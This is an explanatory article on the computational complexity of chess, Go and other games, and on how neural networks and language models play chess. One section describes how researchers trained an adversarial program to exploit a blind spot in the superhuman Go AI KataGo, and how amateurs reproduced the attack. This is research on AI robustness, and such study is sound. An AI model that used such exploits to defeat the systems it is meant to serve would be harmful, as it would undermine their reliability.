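In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein published a proof that, when the board can be any size, no fast method can tell who wins from every position. The proof applies to reasoning as much as to search, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary board. Nobody knows how to prove that a particular endgame table has no short, fast description.

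### P, PSPACE and EXPTIME

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the length of the input, *n*. A problem is in the class *P* if some program always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It is in *EXPTIME* if some program always solves it in a number of steps that is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of *n*, such as 2^*n*. For an input of 100 symbols, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10^30.

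*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that is at most a fixed power of *n*, however long it takes. Searching a game tree often needs little memory, because the program only has to remember the line of play it is examining.

Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, since a program can't fill more memory than it has time to write to. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, because a memory of *m* bits can hold only 2^*m* different contents, and a program whose memory returned to an earlier state would repeat itself forever. A program that finishes must therefore do so within 2^*m* steps.

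A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly.

### From a game of switches to a chess position

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win from any given chess position on an *n*×*n* board is EXPTIME-complete. In this version of chess, each side has one king and there is no fifty-move rule. *Playing Games with Algorithms* adds that the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow as a fractional power of *n*, and that the proof doesn't need knights.

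This problem is in EXPTIME. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(*n*²) arrangements, and retrograde analysis can determine whether each is a win, loss or draw in exponential time overall.

The hard part is translating every other problem in EXPTIME into chess. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game that Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had proved EXPTIME-complete in 1979. Zhang (2022), in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*, describes this game using logical formulas, whose variables we can think of as switches. Each player has their own switches and must flip exactly one each turn. Each player also has a list of losing combinations, such as "switches 2 and 5 are on and switch 9 is off". A player loses if any combination on their own list holds after their move.

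Games like this can imitate very long computations. Imagine a simple computer with one long row of memory cells, where each cell's contents depend only on what that cell and its two neighbours held one step earlier. One player claims that a certain cell holds "yes" at step 2^100. To support this, the player states what those three cells held one step earlier. The opponent challenges one of the three statements, which the player must then support in the same way.

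If the original claim is true, the player can keep telling the truth. If it is false, at least one of the three supporting statements must be false, and the opponent can challenge that one. When the players get back to step 0, the computer's input shows who is right. The players only need to keep track of the current claims, a cell number, and a step number. About a hundred switches can store a number as large as 2^100, so a small game can determine the result of an enormous computation.

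Even a game on a very simple board can take exponential time to solve. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes one such game, Linear Chess, in which two armies fill a single row and only the two pieces where they meet can fight.

In the chess version, each switch is a small group of pieces containing a rook. The player who controls the switch flips it by moving the rook, which changes which exits nearby queens can use. If Black's move completes a combination on Black's losing list, White's queens can leave through the open exits and travel up the board to an area that represents that combination. One of them can then enter the enclosure around Black's king, where no piece can move, and give checkmate. Black's queens have similar routes to White's king.

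The rest of the position must stop the players from doing anything else. According to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), the pawns are deadlocked, so a player who lets an enemy pawn capture something loses. With best play, either White wins or Black draws by repetition. White can force a win exactly when the corresponding player can win the game of switches.

Zhang proved that selfmates, chess problems in which White has to force Black to give checkmate, are EXPTIME-complete too. He adapted the construction by redesigning only the area around the kings.

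### Why no method can be fast

Completeness proves that chess is hard only if some problem in EXPTIME has no fast solution. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that such problems exist, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem.

Suppose a program, Judge, ran in polynomial time and could take the text of any program, *n* symbols long, and determine whether that program answers "yes" within 2^*n* steps when given its own text as input. We could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Judge on its input and gives the opposite answer. Contrary would take only slightly longer than Judge, so we could add useless comments to its text until *n* was large enough for it to finish within 2^*n* steps.

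Now we give Contrary its own text. If Contrary answers "yes", Judge should have reported "yes", which would have made Contrary answer "no". If Contrary answers "no", the same reasoning would have made it answer "yes". Both cases are impossible, so Judge can't exist. The problem is still in EXPTIME, because a slower program can run the text for 2^*n* steps and check the result.

A fast method for chess would give us Judge, because we could translate any question about a program into a chess position and get the answer by finding out whether White wins. No such method can exist, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Stockmeyer and Meyer recall in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that they first combined a hierarchy theorem with a fast translation in 1972, to show that certain natural problems need at least exponential time.

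The contradiction follows from Judge's answers and running time, however Judge works. Judge could list positions, prove theorems, invent new concepts or train a neural network. A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer is also a program, so there are infinitely many positions it cannot settle in polynomial time.

Reasoning could still be vastly faster than listing positions, even if it takes exponential time. The theorem shows only that the time grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed power of *n*, which may be a fraction. If that power were ½, the minimum time would grow like 2^√*n*, while the number of arrangements grows like 13^(*n*²). On a 100×100 board, these formulas give about a thousand and 10^11,139.

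The theorem also limits how quickly a program can find the answer, but it doesn't limit how short a proof of the answer can be. Every win for White might have a short proof that is very hard to find. Chess would then be in *NP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time, and NP would equal EXPTIME. Most researchers think NP is smaller than EXPTIME, but the time hierarchy theorem doesn't prove this.

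The theorem by itself also doesn't rule out a fast method that uses random choices or a quantum computer and is very likely, but not certain, to be right. Random choices alone probably don't make such a method possible. Stockmeyer and Meyer cite a 1997 proof that, under a plausible assumption about circuits, any problem with a fast randomised method also has a fast method without randomness.

### Go, checkers and limits on the number of moves

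J. M. Robson proved similar theorems for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), researchers had previously shown only that these games are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Robson's result for Go assumes the Japanese ko rule, which forbids immediate recaptures that restore the previous position, but allows longer cycles.

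The earlier proof for Go also translated another game into Go. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, began with a word game in which each player names a place that starts with the last letter of the previous one. They built Go positions in which a huge group of white stones is almost surrounded, and the result depends on whether the group escapes. The only gap leads into a network of corridors laid out like a map of the possible words, so the players effectively have to play the word game.

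Berlekamp and Wolfe analysed late Go endings by adding up separate regions. Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that solving such endings is PSPACE-hard in general, even though each region on its own has only a small game tree.

The theorem for chess depends on allowing extremely long games. Suppose instead that a game is drawn after some number of moves without a capture or pawn move, where that number is at most a fixed power of *n*. There can be at most *n*² captures, and each pawn can advance fewer than *n* times, so the whole game's length is also at most a fixed power of *n*. A program can then search the game tree while storing only one line of play at a time, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

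James Storer proved in 1983 that a related problem is PSPACE-complete. It asks whether White can give mate within a given number of moves, where that number may grow as a power of *n*. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* compares the possible limits:

| Can White force mate on an *n*×*n* board? | Complexity | Is a polynomial-time method possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a fixed number of moves, such as three | In P | Yes |
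| Within a number of moves that grows as a power of *n* | PSPACE-complete | Only if P equals PSPACE |
| With no limit | EXPTIME-complete | No |

Nearly all researchers believe that P and PSPACE are different, but this is a conjecture. Proving that P and NP are different would settle it, because NP lies inside PSPACE. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) treated the P versus NP question as still open on 24 November 2026 and put his confidence that the two are different at 96 per cent.

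Widely used conjectures of this kind can be wrong. Many lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that finding a way to make a logical formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in autumn 2026, and every bound that relied on it lost its support. The refutation did not affect the theorems of Fraenkel and Lichtenstein and of Robson.

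### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how the time grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't apply to the 8×8 board, which is a single finite problem. Checkers, for example, is EXPTIME-complete on boards of arbitrary size, but Schaeffer's team weakly solved it on the ordinary board.

Likewise, a method can be fast in theory without being fast on problems of realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main result still tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

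The theorem also doesn't show that typical positions are hard. It guarantees that every program will be slow on infinitely many positions, but those could be a tiny fraction of the total. The positions in the proof consist of walls, corridors and switches that would never arise in a normal game.

The theorem doesn't show that the starting position is hard. Larger boards have no standard starting position, but we could choose one for each size. If those positions were all draws, a program that always printed "draw" would give the right value for each of them, however hard other positions were. Lichtenstein and Sipser likewise said their own result had "no a priori relevance" to finding an optimal strategy from an empty Go board.

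In Hex, the winner from the starting position is easy to determine, even though arbitrary positions are hard to evaluate. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but a short strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player wins from an empty board of any size. Chess could also have a short proof of its starting position's value, even if perfect play from every position is hard.

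Fraenkel later discussed whether chess, like Nim, might have an easy strategy despite its huge number of possible moves. He thought this was unlikely and cited the theorem he had proved with Lichtenstein.

The theorem shows that chess has no rule like Bouton's that a player could apply quickly to every position on boards of every size. It is weaker evidence against a simple rule for ordinary chess, because such a rule could rely on features of the 8×8 board, such as how few pieces there are and how quickly they can reach each other. It is still some evidence, because a simple rule for the 8×8 board might also be likely to work on larger boards, where the theorem shows it would fail or become slow.

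### A problem too large for the universe

A problem of fixed size can be proved difficult. In 1974 Stockmeyer and Meyer found a natural problem, with inputs of at most 610 symbols, that no computer that fits in the known universe could solve in every case.

The problem is to decide whether statements in a simple logical language are true. The statements are about whole numbers and finite sets of them, and can use "and", "not", "there is" and "for every". For example, one true statement is that for every number there is a larger one. A single program can decide any statement in the language, given enough time.

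Time alone is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a machine could look up each answer in a prepared table. Stockmeyer and Meyer therefore counted the gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. Any table would have to be part of the circuit, so the gate count includes it. They proved that a circuit that is right about every statement of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10^125 gates. That many gates would not fit in the known universe, even if each were as small as a proton.

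There are more ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of about 430 bits than there are circuits with up to 10^125 gates, so some of these assignments need a larger circuit. Stockmeyer and Meyer put all the assignments in a fixed order and picked the first one that needs a larger circuit. Their language can describe this assignment, so for each string they could write a statement of 610 symbols that is true exactly when the assignment gives "yes". If a smaller circuit could decide which statements in the language are true, it could therefore also compute the assignment, which is impossible.

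They compared this to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase seems to name the integer in only eighteen syllables. In the proof, a short statement similarly describes something that only an enormous circuit can compute.

They also proved that even a circuit that makes random choices, and is right about each statement with probability at least two thirds, still needs more than 10^125 gates for statements of up to 614 symbols. But they couldn't show that most statements are hard, and called this question "wide open".

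Nobody has proved anything comparable for chess on a particular board. On the ordinary board, the bound could not reach 10^125, because a table of all legal positions has only about 5 × 10^44 entries. Stockmeyer and Meyer's language can describe any computation that uses an exponential amount of *memory*, which is enough to examine all possible circuits. Chess positions can imitate computations that take exponential *time*, and nobody knows whether any of these need exponentially large circuits. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem is therefore consistent with each board size having its own small circuit that plays perfectly, as long as no program can quickly produce all these circuits.

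### Games that no program can play perfectly

Retrograde analysis would eventually give perfect play for chess on any finite board. In 1957 the logician Michael Rabin described a game in which one player has a winning strategy but no program can carry it out, even with unlimited time.

The game uses an endless list of numbers that a program can generate. The first player chooses a number *i*, the second player chooses *j*, and the first player then chooses *k*. The first player wins if the *k*th number on the list equals *i* + *j*, and the second player wins otherwise. A referee can always determine the winner by generating the list up to its *k*th entry.

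No computer can play the game perfectly, because of a list that Emil Post constructed in 1944. Post's method numbers all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs them side by side. The first time program number *e* prints a number greater than 2*e*, that number goes on the list. Only programs with numbers below *n* can add a number from 0 to 2*n*, so at most *n* of those 2*n* + 1 numbers are on the list. Infinitely many numbers therefore stay off the list, and the second player can always win by choosing *j* so that *i* + *j* is one of those numbers.

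Suppose a program could always make this choice. Another program could then use it to find a winning reply *j* to each *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print *i* + *j* each time. It would print infinitely many different numbers, none of them on the list. But eventually it would print a number more than twice its own program number, and the first such number is on the list. This is a contradiction, so no program can play the winning strategy.

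A program can still play this game very well. If we replace 2*e* by 1,000*e* in the construction, only about one number in a thousand can be on the list. A program that picks *j* at random from a large enough range then wins about 99.9 per cent of the time, although perfect play remains impossible.

Rabin invented his game for the purpose, but the trading card game Magic: The Gathering has a similar property. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how two players with tournament-legal decks can reach a position that runs any chosen computer program. The players' creatures act as the computer's memory. Each creature's type represents a symbol, and its strength represents that symbol's distance from the place where the computer is working. Once the players reach this position, every move is forced, and the first player wins if and only if the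 program eventually stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. It follows that no method can work out the result of every position in Magic, even when the players have no decisions left to make. This is possible because the cards can create an unlimited number of creatures, so the game has infinitely many positions.

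## Chess and Go networks that choose moves with little or no search

Neural networks for chess and Go can play very well without playing perfectly. Some chess networks beat most people without examining any lines of play, yet they occasionally miss a checkmate in one move. In Go, amateurs have learned to beat a program that is far stronger than any professional.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

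In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's search a network could learn to replace. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations across about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single processor 24 years.

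They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict the evaluations. Given a position and a legal move, the network estimates the player's chance of winning after that move. A program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest estimate without examining the opponent's replies.

The network can't have memorised most of its answers. Only 14.7 per cent of the test positions from ordinary games were in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, and only 1.3 per cent of the 10,000 test puzzles were. The network still solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

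In fast games on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They add that ratings from two groups who seldom play each other may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings are much higher than those from ordinary tournaments, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where players have time to punish mistakes.

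The network was also much weaker than the engine it learned from. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 when given 50 milliseconds per legal move, the setting that produced the training data. A player rated 412 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent against them. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

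Even accurate estimates don't always produce a strategy. The training data gave every forced mate a value of 100 per cent, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves. It can keep switching from one winning plan to another until the game is drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, so the network achieved its rating of 2895 with a little search.

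### Leela's networks

Leela Chess Zero's networks learn from Leela's own search instead of Stockfish's. When Leela plays against itself, it uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly extends the lines of play that look most promising and counts how often it tries each move. Training adjusts the network so that one output, the policy, predicts those counts from the position alone, and a second output predicts the result of the game.

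BT4 is one of the strongest networks the Leela project has released. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested it on Lichess puzzles with a single pass per move and no search:

| Puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 70.7% |

BT4 found 70 per cent of the five-move mates without search, which is remarkable. But it also missed about 80 of the 20,000 mates in one. A few lines of code that try every legal move and check for mate would have found them all.

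Later networks are more efficient. DeepMind's network treats the squares as a single line of symbols, so a1 and h8 are far apart in the line even though a bishop can move between them in one move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. With one pass per move, its 191-million-parameter version scored 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest network, and used about a fiftieth as much computation as that network. It scored 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best move.

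Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve on this by dropping the imitation of search. A move that a search often tries isn't necessarily the best one for a player who can't search, and a player without search also ends up in different positions. They had the released network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. After about two thousand training steps, the share of their puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the share of mates in four rose from 77 to 81 per cent, but its playing strength barely changed. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most on puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a network plays in general.

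*CHSM8* (2026) used games against Stockfish to rate DeepMind's networks, and gave the 136-million-parameter version 2584 and the 270-million-parameter version 2505. In the original tournament, the larger network was rated 40 points higher than the smaller one. Differences of this size can depend on the choice of opponents.

### What search adds to the same network

The gain from search is much larger than any of these differences. Each row of the next table shows one network playing with and without search. Ruoss and colleagues measured the first two rows in one tournament. The third comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which uses a different scale, so only its gain can be compared with the others.

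| Network | Policy alone | With search | Positions tried per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 400 | 693 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 | 400 | 566 |
| Self-play network (2026) | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 | 1,593 |

More search brings diminishing returns. For the 2026 network, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move added only 137 points. The program may have been nearing perfect play, or its search may have kept repeating the same misjudgements.

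Better judgement of positions also helps a program that searches. Monroe and colleagues found that their network added more than 100 rating points to the full Leela engine, whereas 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to 17, had added about 46. Leela, using networks of this kind, beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout event and won two other large tournaments. Stockfish was still ahead of Leela on a widely used rating list in April 2026, at 3652 to 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Both engines were rated with search, and no network without search comes close to either.

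### Training moves the search to an earlier time

Networks that play without search have usually been trained on the results of a great deal of search. DeepMind trained its network on 15.3 billion short Stockfish searches. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games of about 200 positions each, from a run in which Leela searched about 600 positions per move. Leela therefore searched roughly 6 × 10^13 positions to produce those games, not far below the 10^14 in the forward search that solved checkers.

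That preparation counts as search, so these networks don't show that reasoning alone can produce strong chess. But they aren't lookup tables either. The training run covered only about one in 10^31 legal positions, and the network plays well in positions that nobody had searched.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training can replace search in the board game Hex. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of those sizes. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This pattern held until the program searched only a single position.

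Jones had expected extra training to replace much less search than it did, because a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet. The result suggests that what a network learns from one position is useful in many others. Training also happens only once, and it reduces the search needed at every move of every later game.

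The results on board size are even more relevant to perfect play. The computation needed to train a program that matched MoHex grew about sevenfold each time the board got one cell wider. The number of ways to fill the board grows much faster, by a factor of 3^19 (more than a billion) from 9×9 to 10×10. Training a program for the 9×9 board took under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a program for the 11×11 board would need only about 50 times as much computation.

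Such a program would not solve 11×11 Hex. Jones's best programs, which searched 64 positions per move, scored about as well as MoHex over 128 games, but that result can't rule out rare mistakes. Jones also warned that the smooth trend might be specific to Hex, which has simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar relationships between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but those findings don't establish how much training a program would need to play chess perfectly.

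### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that generates no positions might still take future moves into account in its internal calculations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in an earlier Leela policy network. That network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 layers, so the researchers could examine what it stores for a particular square.

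"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

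The evidence came from three experiments:

- **Replacing the numbers for one square.** The researchers swapped in numbers from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of White's next move (h4 in the example) typically cut the probability of the right first move by as much as a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the other squares, apart from those that had an obvious reason to matter, had an effect like a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.
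- **Cutting one connection.** One part of the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of White's next move back to the square of the first move. Removing that single link reduced the probability by at least as much as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 links in the same part did much less.
- **Reading out the future move.** A simple program that saw only the network's internal numbers could predict White's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. With an untrained network it managed 15 per cent.

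The first two experiments matter most, because they show that the network uses the information it contains. But the puzzles were unusually tactical, and the network had solved them all. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does consider alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies greatly with the position.

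Look-ahead doesn't guarantee the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the solution first, but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead mechanisms also worked in these positions, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices.

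Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong by playing too safe. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data. That search gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so the error came from what the network had learned, not from its training target. The network had learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles.

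In April 2026, Lin and colleagues traced BT4's calculations in more detail by approximating each stage of the network with thousands of simpler components. Many of these components have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". The team could then see which components led to each candidate move.

In one position, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues found components that carried information about the bishop's control of h7 across the board, and others that represented which squares Black's rook on f7 defended. When they made the network treat h7 as defended, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, as it should if the square were defended.

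They also found that removing White's g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. The network seems to have given too much weight to defensive considerations involving that pawn, whereas a player who checks that Black's king has no escape can ignore everything else.

Across many positions, the components behind BT4's top two moves overlapped by only about 7 per cent, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. This resembles a small search in some ways, but BT4 has 15 layers and does the same amount of computation in every position. It can't continue a line until the outcome is certain, as a search can, and it doesn't produce an argument that anyone could check. The simpler components also only approximate the network's calculations, so they don't fully explain how it chooses a move.

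### Checking for perfect play

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used endgame tables to compare Leela's choices with perfect play in some small endings, counting a move as a mistake if it gave away a win or a draw. A stronger network made fewer mistakes than a weaker one, and adding search removed many of the rest, but Leela still didn't play perfectly. In some positions, search replaced the network's correct first choice with a mistake.

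A network that was wrong about only one in a million of the positions in the seven-piece tables would still be wrong about roughly 420 million of them.

Errors also become more common in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They first removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network on such positions and on other unusual ones.

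The network had learned the rules well. It chose a legal move every time in familiar positions and about 97 per cent of the time in the kinds of positions removed from its training data. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, more than any real game allows, 90 per cent of its moves were legal. Its ability to pick the best move declined more in unfamiliar positions. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56 per cent of ordinary test positions, about 30 per cent of those with extra pieces, and 2 per cent of those with many knights. Some of the other moves may have been just as good, since a player with a dozen extra knights can usually win in many ways. In puzzles with extra pieces, where only one move works, the network did nearly as well as in ordinary puzzles.

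The result was clearer in whole games, where the network played five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. An engine that searches can use the same method in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, but the network relies on patterns from positions in its training data.

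This matters for solving chess because most legal positions are unlike the ones the network was trained on. Nearly all legal positions contain promoted pieces, but by the researchers' definition such positions made up less than half a per cent of the training data. A network could play superbly in normal games and still be unreliable in most of the positions that a strong solution has to cover. Even a weak solution needs a reply to every move the opponent could make, however bizarre.

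A game can be hard for a network to learn for reasons other than its size. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim, where Bouton's rule gives perfect play. The programs learned to play well with a few heaps, but learning slowed dramatically as the number of heaps grew, and with seven heaps the program made little progress.

Zhou and Riis explain this by imagining that part of the board is hidden. In chess, seeing half the board often gives you a good idea of who is winning, for instance if one side has an extra queen there. In Nim, seeing every heap but one tells you almost nothing, because the position is lost for the player to move at exactly one size of the hidden heap and won at every other size. A network usually improves by finding partial patterns that help a little and then refining them. In Nim, it can find hardly any such patterns until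 it has learned the whole rule.

This is a limit of the training method, not of neural networks in general. Someone who knows the rule could build a small network that applies it, but a system that learns only from the results of games may never find it. The same could be true of a hidden rule in chess, if there is one, so the success of learned judgement in chess is weak evidence about whether such a rule exists.

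### How amateurs learned to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human when it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It only had to find positions that KataGo misjudges, so it didn't need to be good at Go in general.

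In Go, connected stones share their *liberties*, the empty points next to them. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The adversary first makes a small living group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo still evaluates the ring as safe and its win as almost certain, and plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the ring's liberties. By the time KataGo detects the danger, it can't save the ring, and it loses so many stones that it loses the game.

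The adversary won every game in a large test against KataGo playing without search. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. More search helps KataGo, but it uses its network to choose which moves to examine, so it tends to neglect moves that would save a group the network evaluates as safe.

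People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The attack also works against other strong Go programs, including some the adversary never played during training.

A short program can assess the ring by following the connected stones, marking each one to avoid counting it twice, and listing the empty points beside them. One suggested explanation for KataGo's error is that its network passes information from each stone to its neighbours, which works for groups that branch but goes wrong when the stones form a loop. If so, the network learned a method that is nearly always right instead of the exact one, and the method seldom failed in ordinary games, so training did little to correct it.

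In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add examples of the attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds in which the attacker and KataGo train against each other | 81% |
| A transformer replaces KataGo's usual kind of network | 78% |

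The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced, but none stopped a new adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring. The transformer result is also evidence that the original type of network was not the only cause.

Better training might produce a robust Go program, and Tseng and colleagues did not prove that one is impossible. But a long record of wins against strong opponents can't establish that a strategy is perfect. KataGo had such a record before anyone trained an opponent to look for its mistakes. Chess networks have had less of this kind of testing, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play might expose weaknesses in their network.

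## Language models that reason about chess in words

Chess networks such as Leela's output a move without giving reasons. General language models, the kind behind chatbots, can write out an analysis before choosing a move, so they are the closest existing thing to a player who thinks instead of running an engine. In late 2026, the best of them find single moves about as well as strong tournament players, but play whole games about as well as strong club players. They are still far weaker than engines, and weaker than the best networks that play without search.

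### Finding one move

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, consists of 100 positions that appear in no book or database. A program generated them by playing six random moves for each side and then continuing with Stockfish set to a random strength. It kept positions where full-strength Stockfish found a single best move that the weaker version had missed, and discarded those where that move was an obvious capture. A language model gets each position as a line of text, can write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and must name the exact move.

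When Epoch AI released the puzzles in December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40 per cent of them. A year later the best score was 83 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. That score is from a second version of the test, released in October 2026. Auditors had found that several versions of Anthropic's Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move, so models that run out of tokens now get a last request for an answer.

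Five people also tried 20 puzzles each. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75 per cent right. A player rated 2265 got 50 per cent, and the other two got 47 and 40 per cent. The best model got 83 per cent, but this doesn't prove that it is better than the top two players. With only 20 puzzles, chance could easily move a person's score by 15 or 20 percentage points. The players also received slightly harder puzzles than average and spent only a few minutes on each.

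### Playing whole games

Language models were very bad at playing full games until recently. A game can take forty or more good moves in a row, rather than the one needed for a puzzle. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won by checkmate in 0.7 per cent of their games, and most of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. Reasoning models won by checkmate in 45 per cent. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting, but at its low setting it reached a rating of only about 758 against a weakened engine.

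The same model won an exhibition tournament for language models that the competition platform Kaggle held in August 2025. The Spectator called the play "woeful". The models often played sensible openings, probably because they had read so many of them, but made serious errors later in the game.

The level has risen a long way since then. One public list rates language models by their games against each other and against engines of known strength. On every turn the model receives the current position and the moves so far. If it tries an illegal move it gets one more chance, and a second illegal move loses the game. These are some of the entries from early December 2026:

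| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Illegal first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 0.5% |
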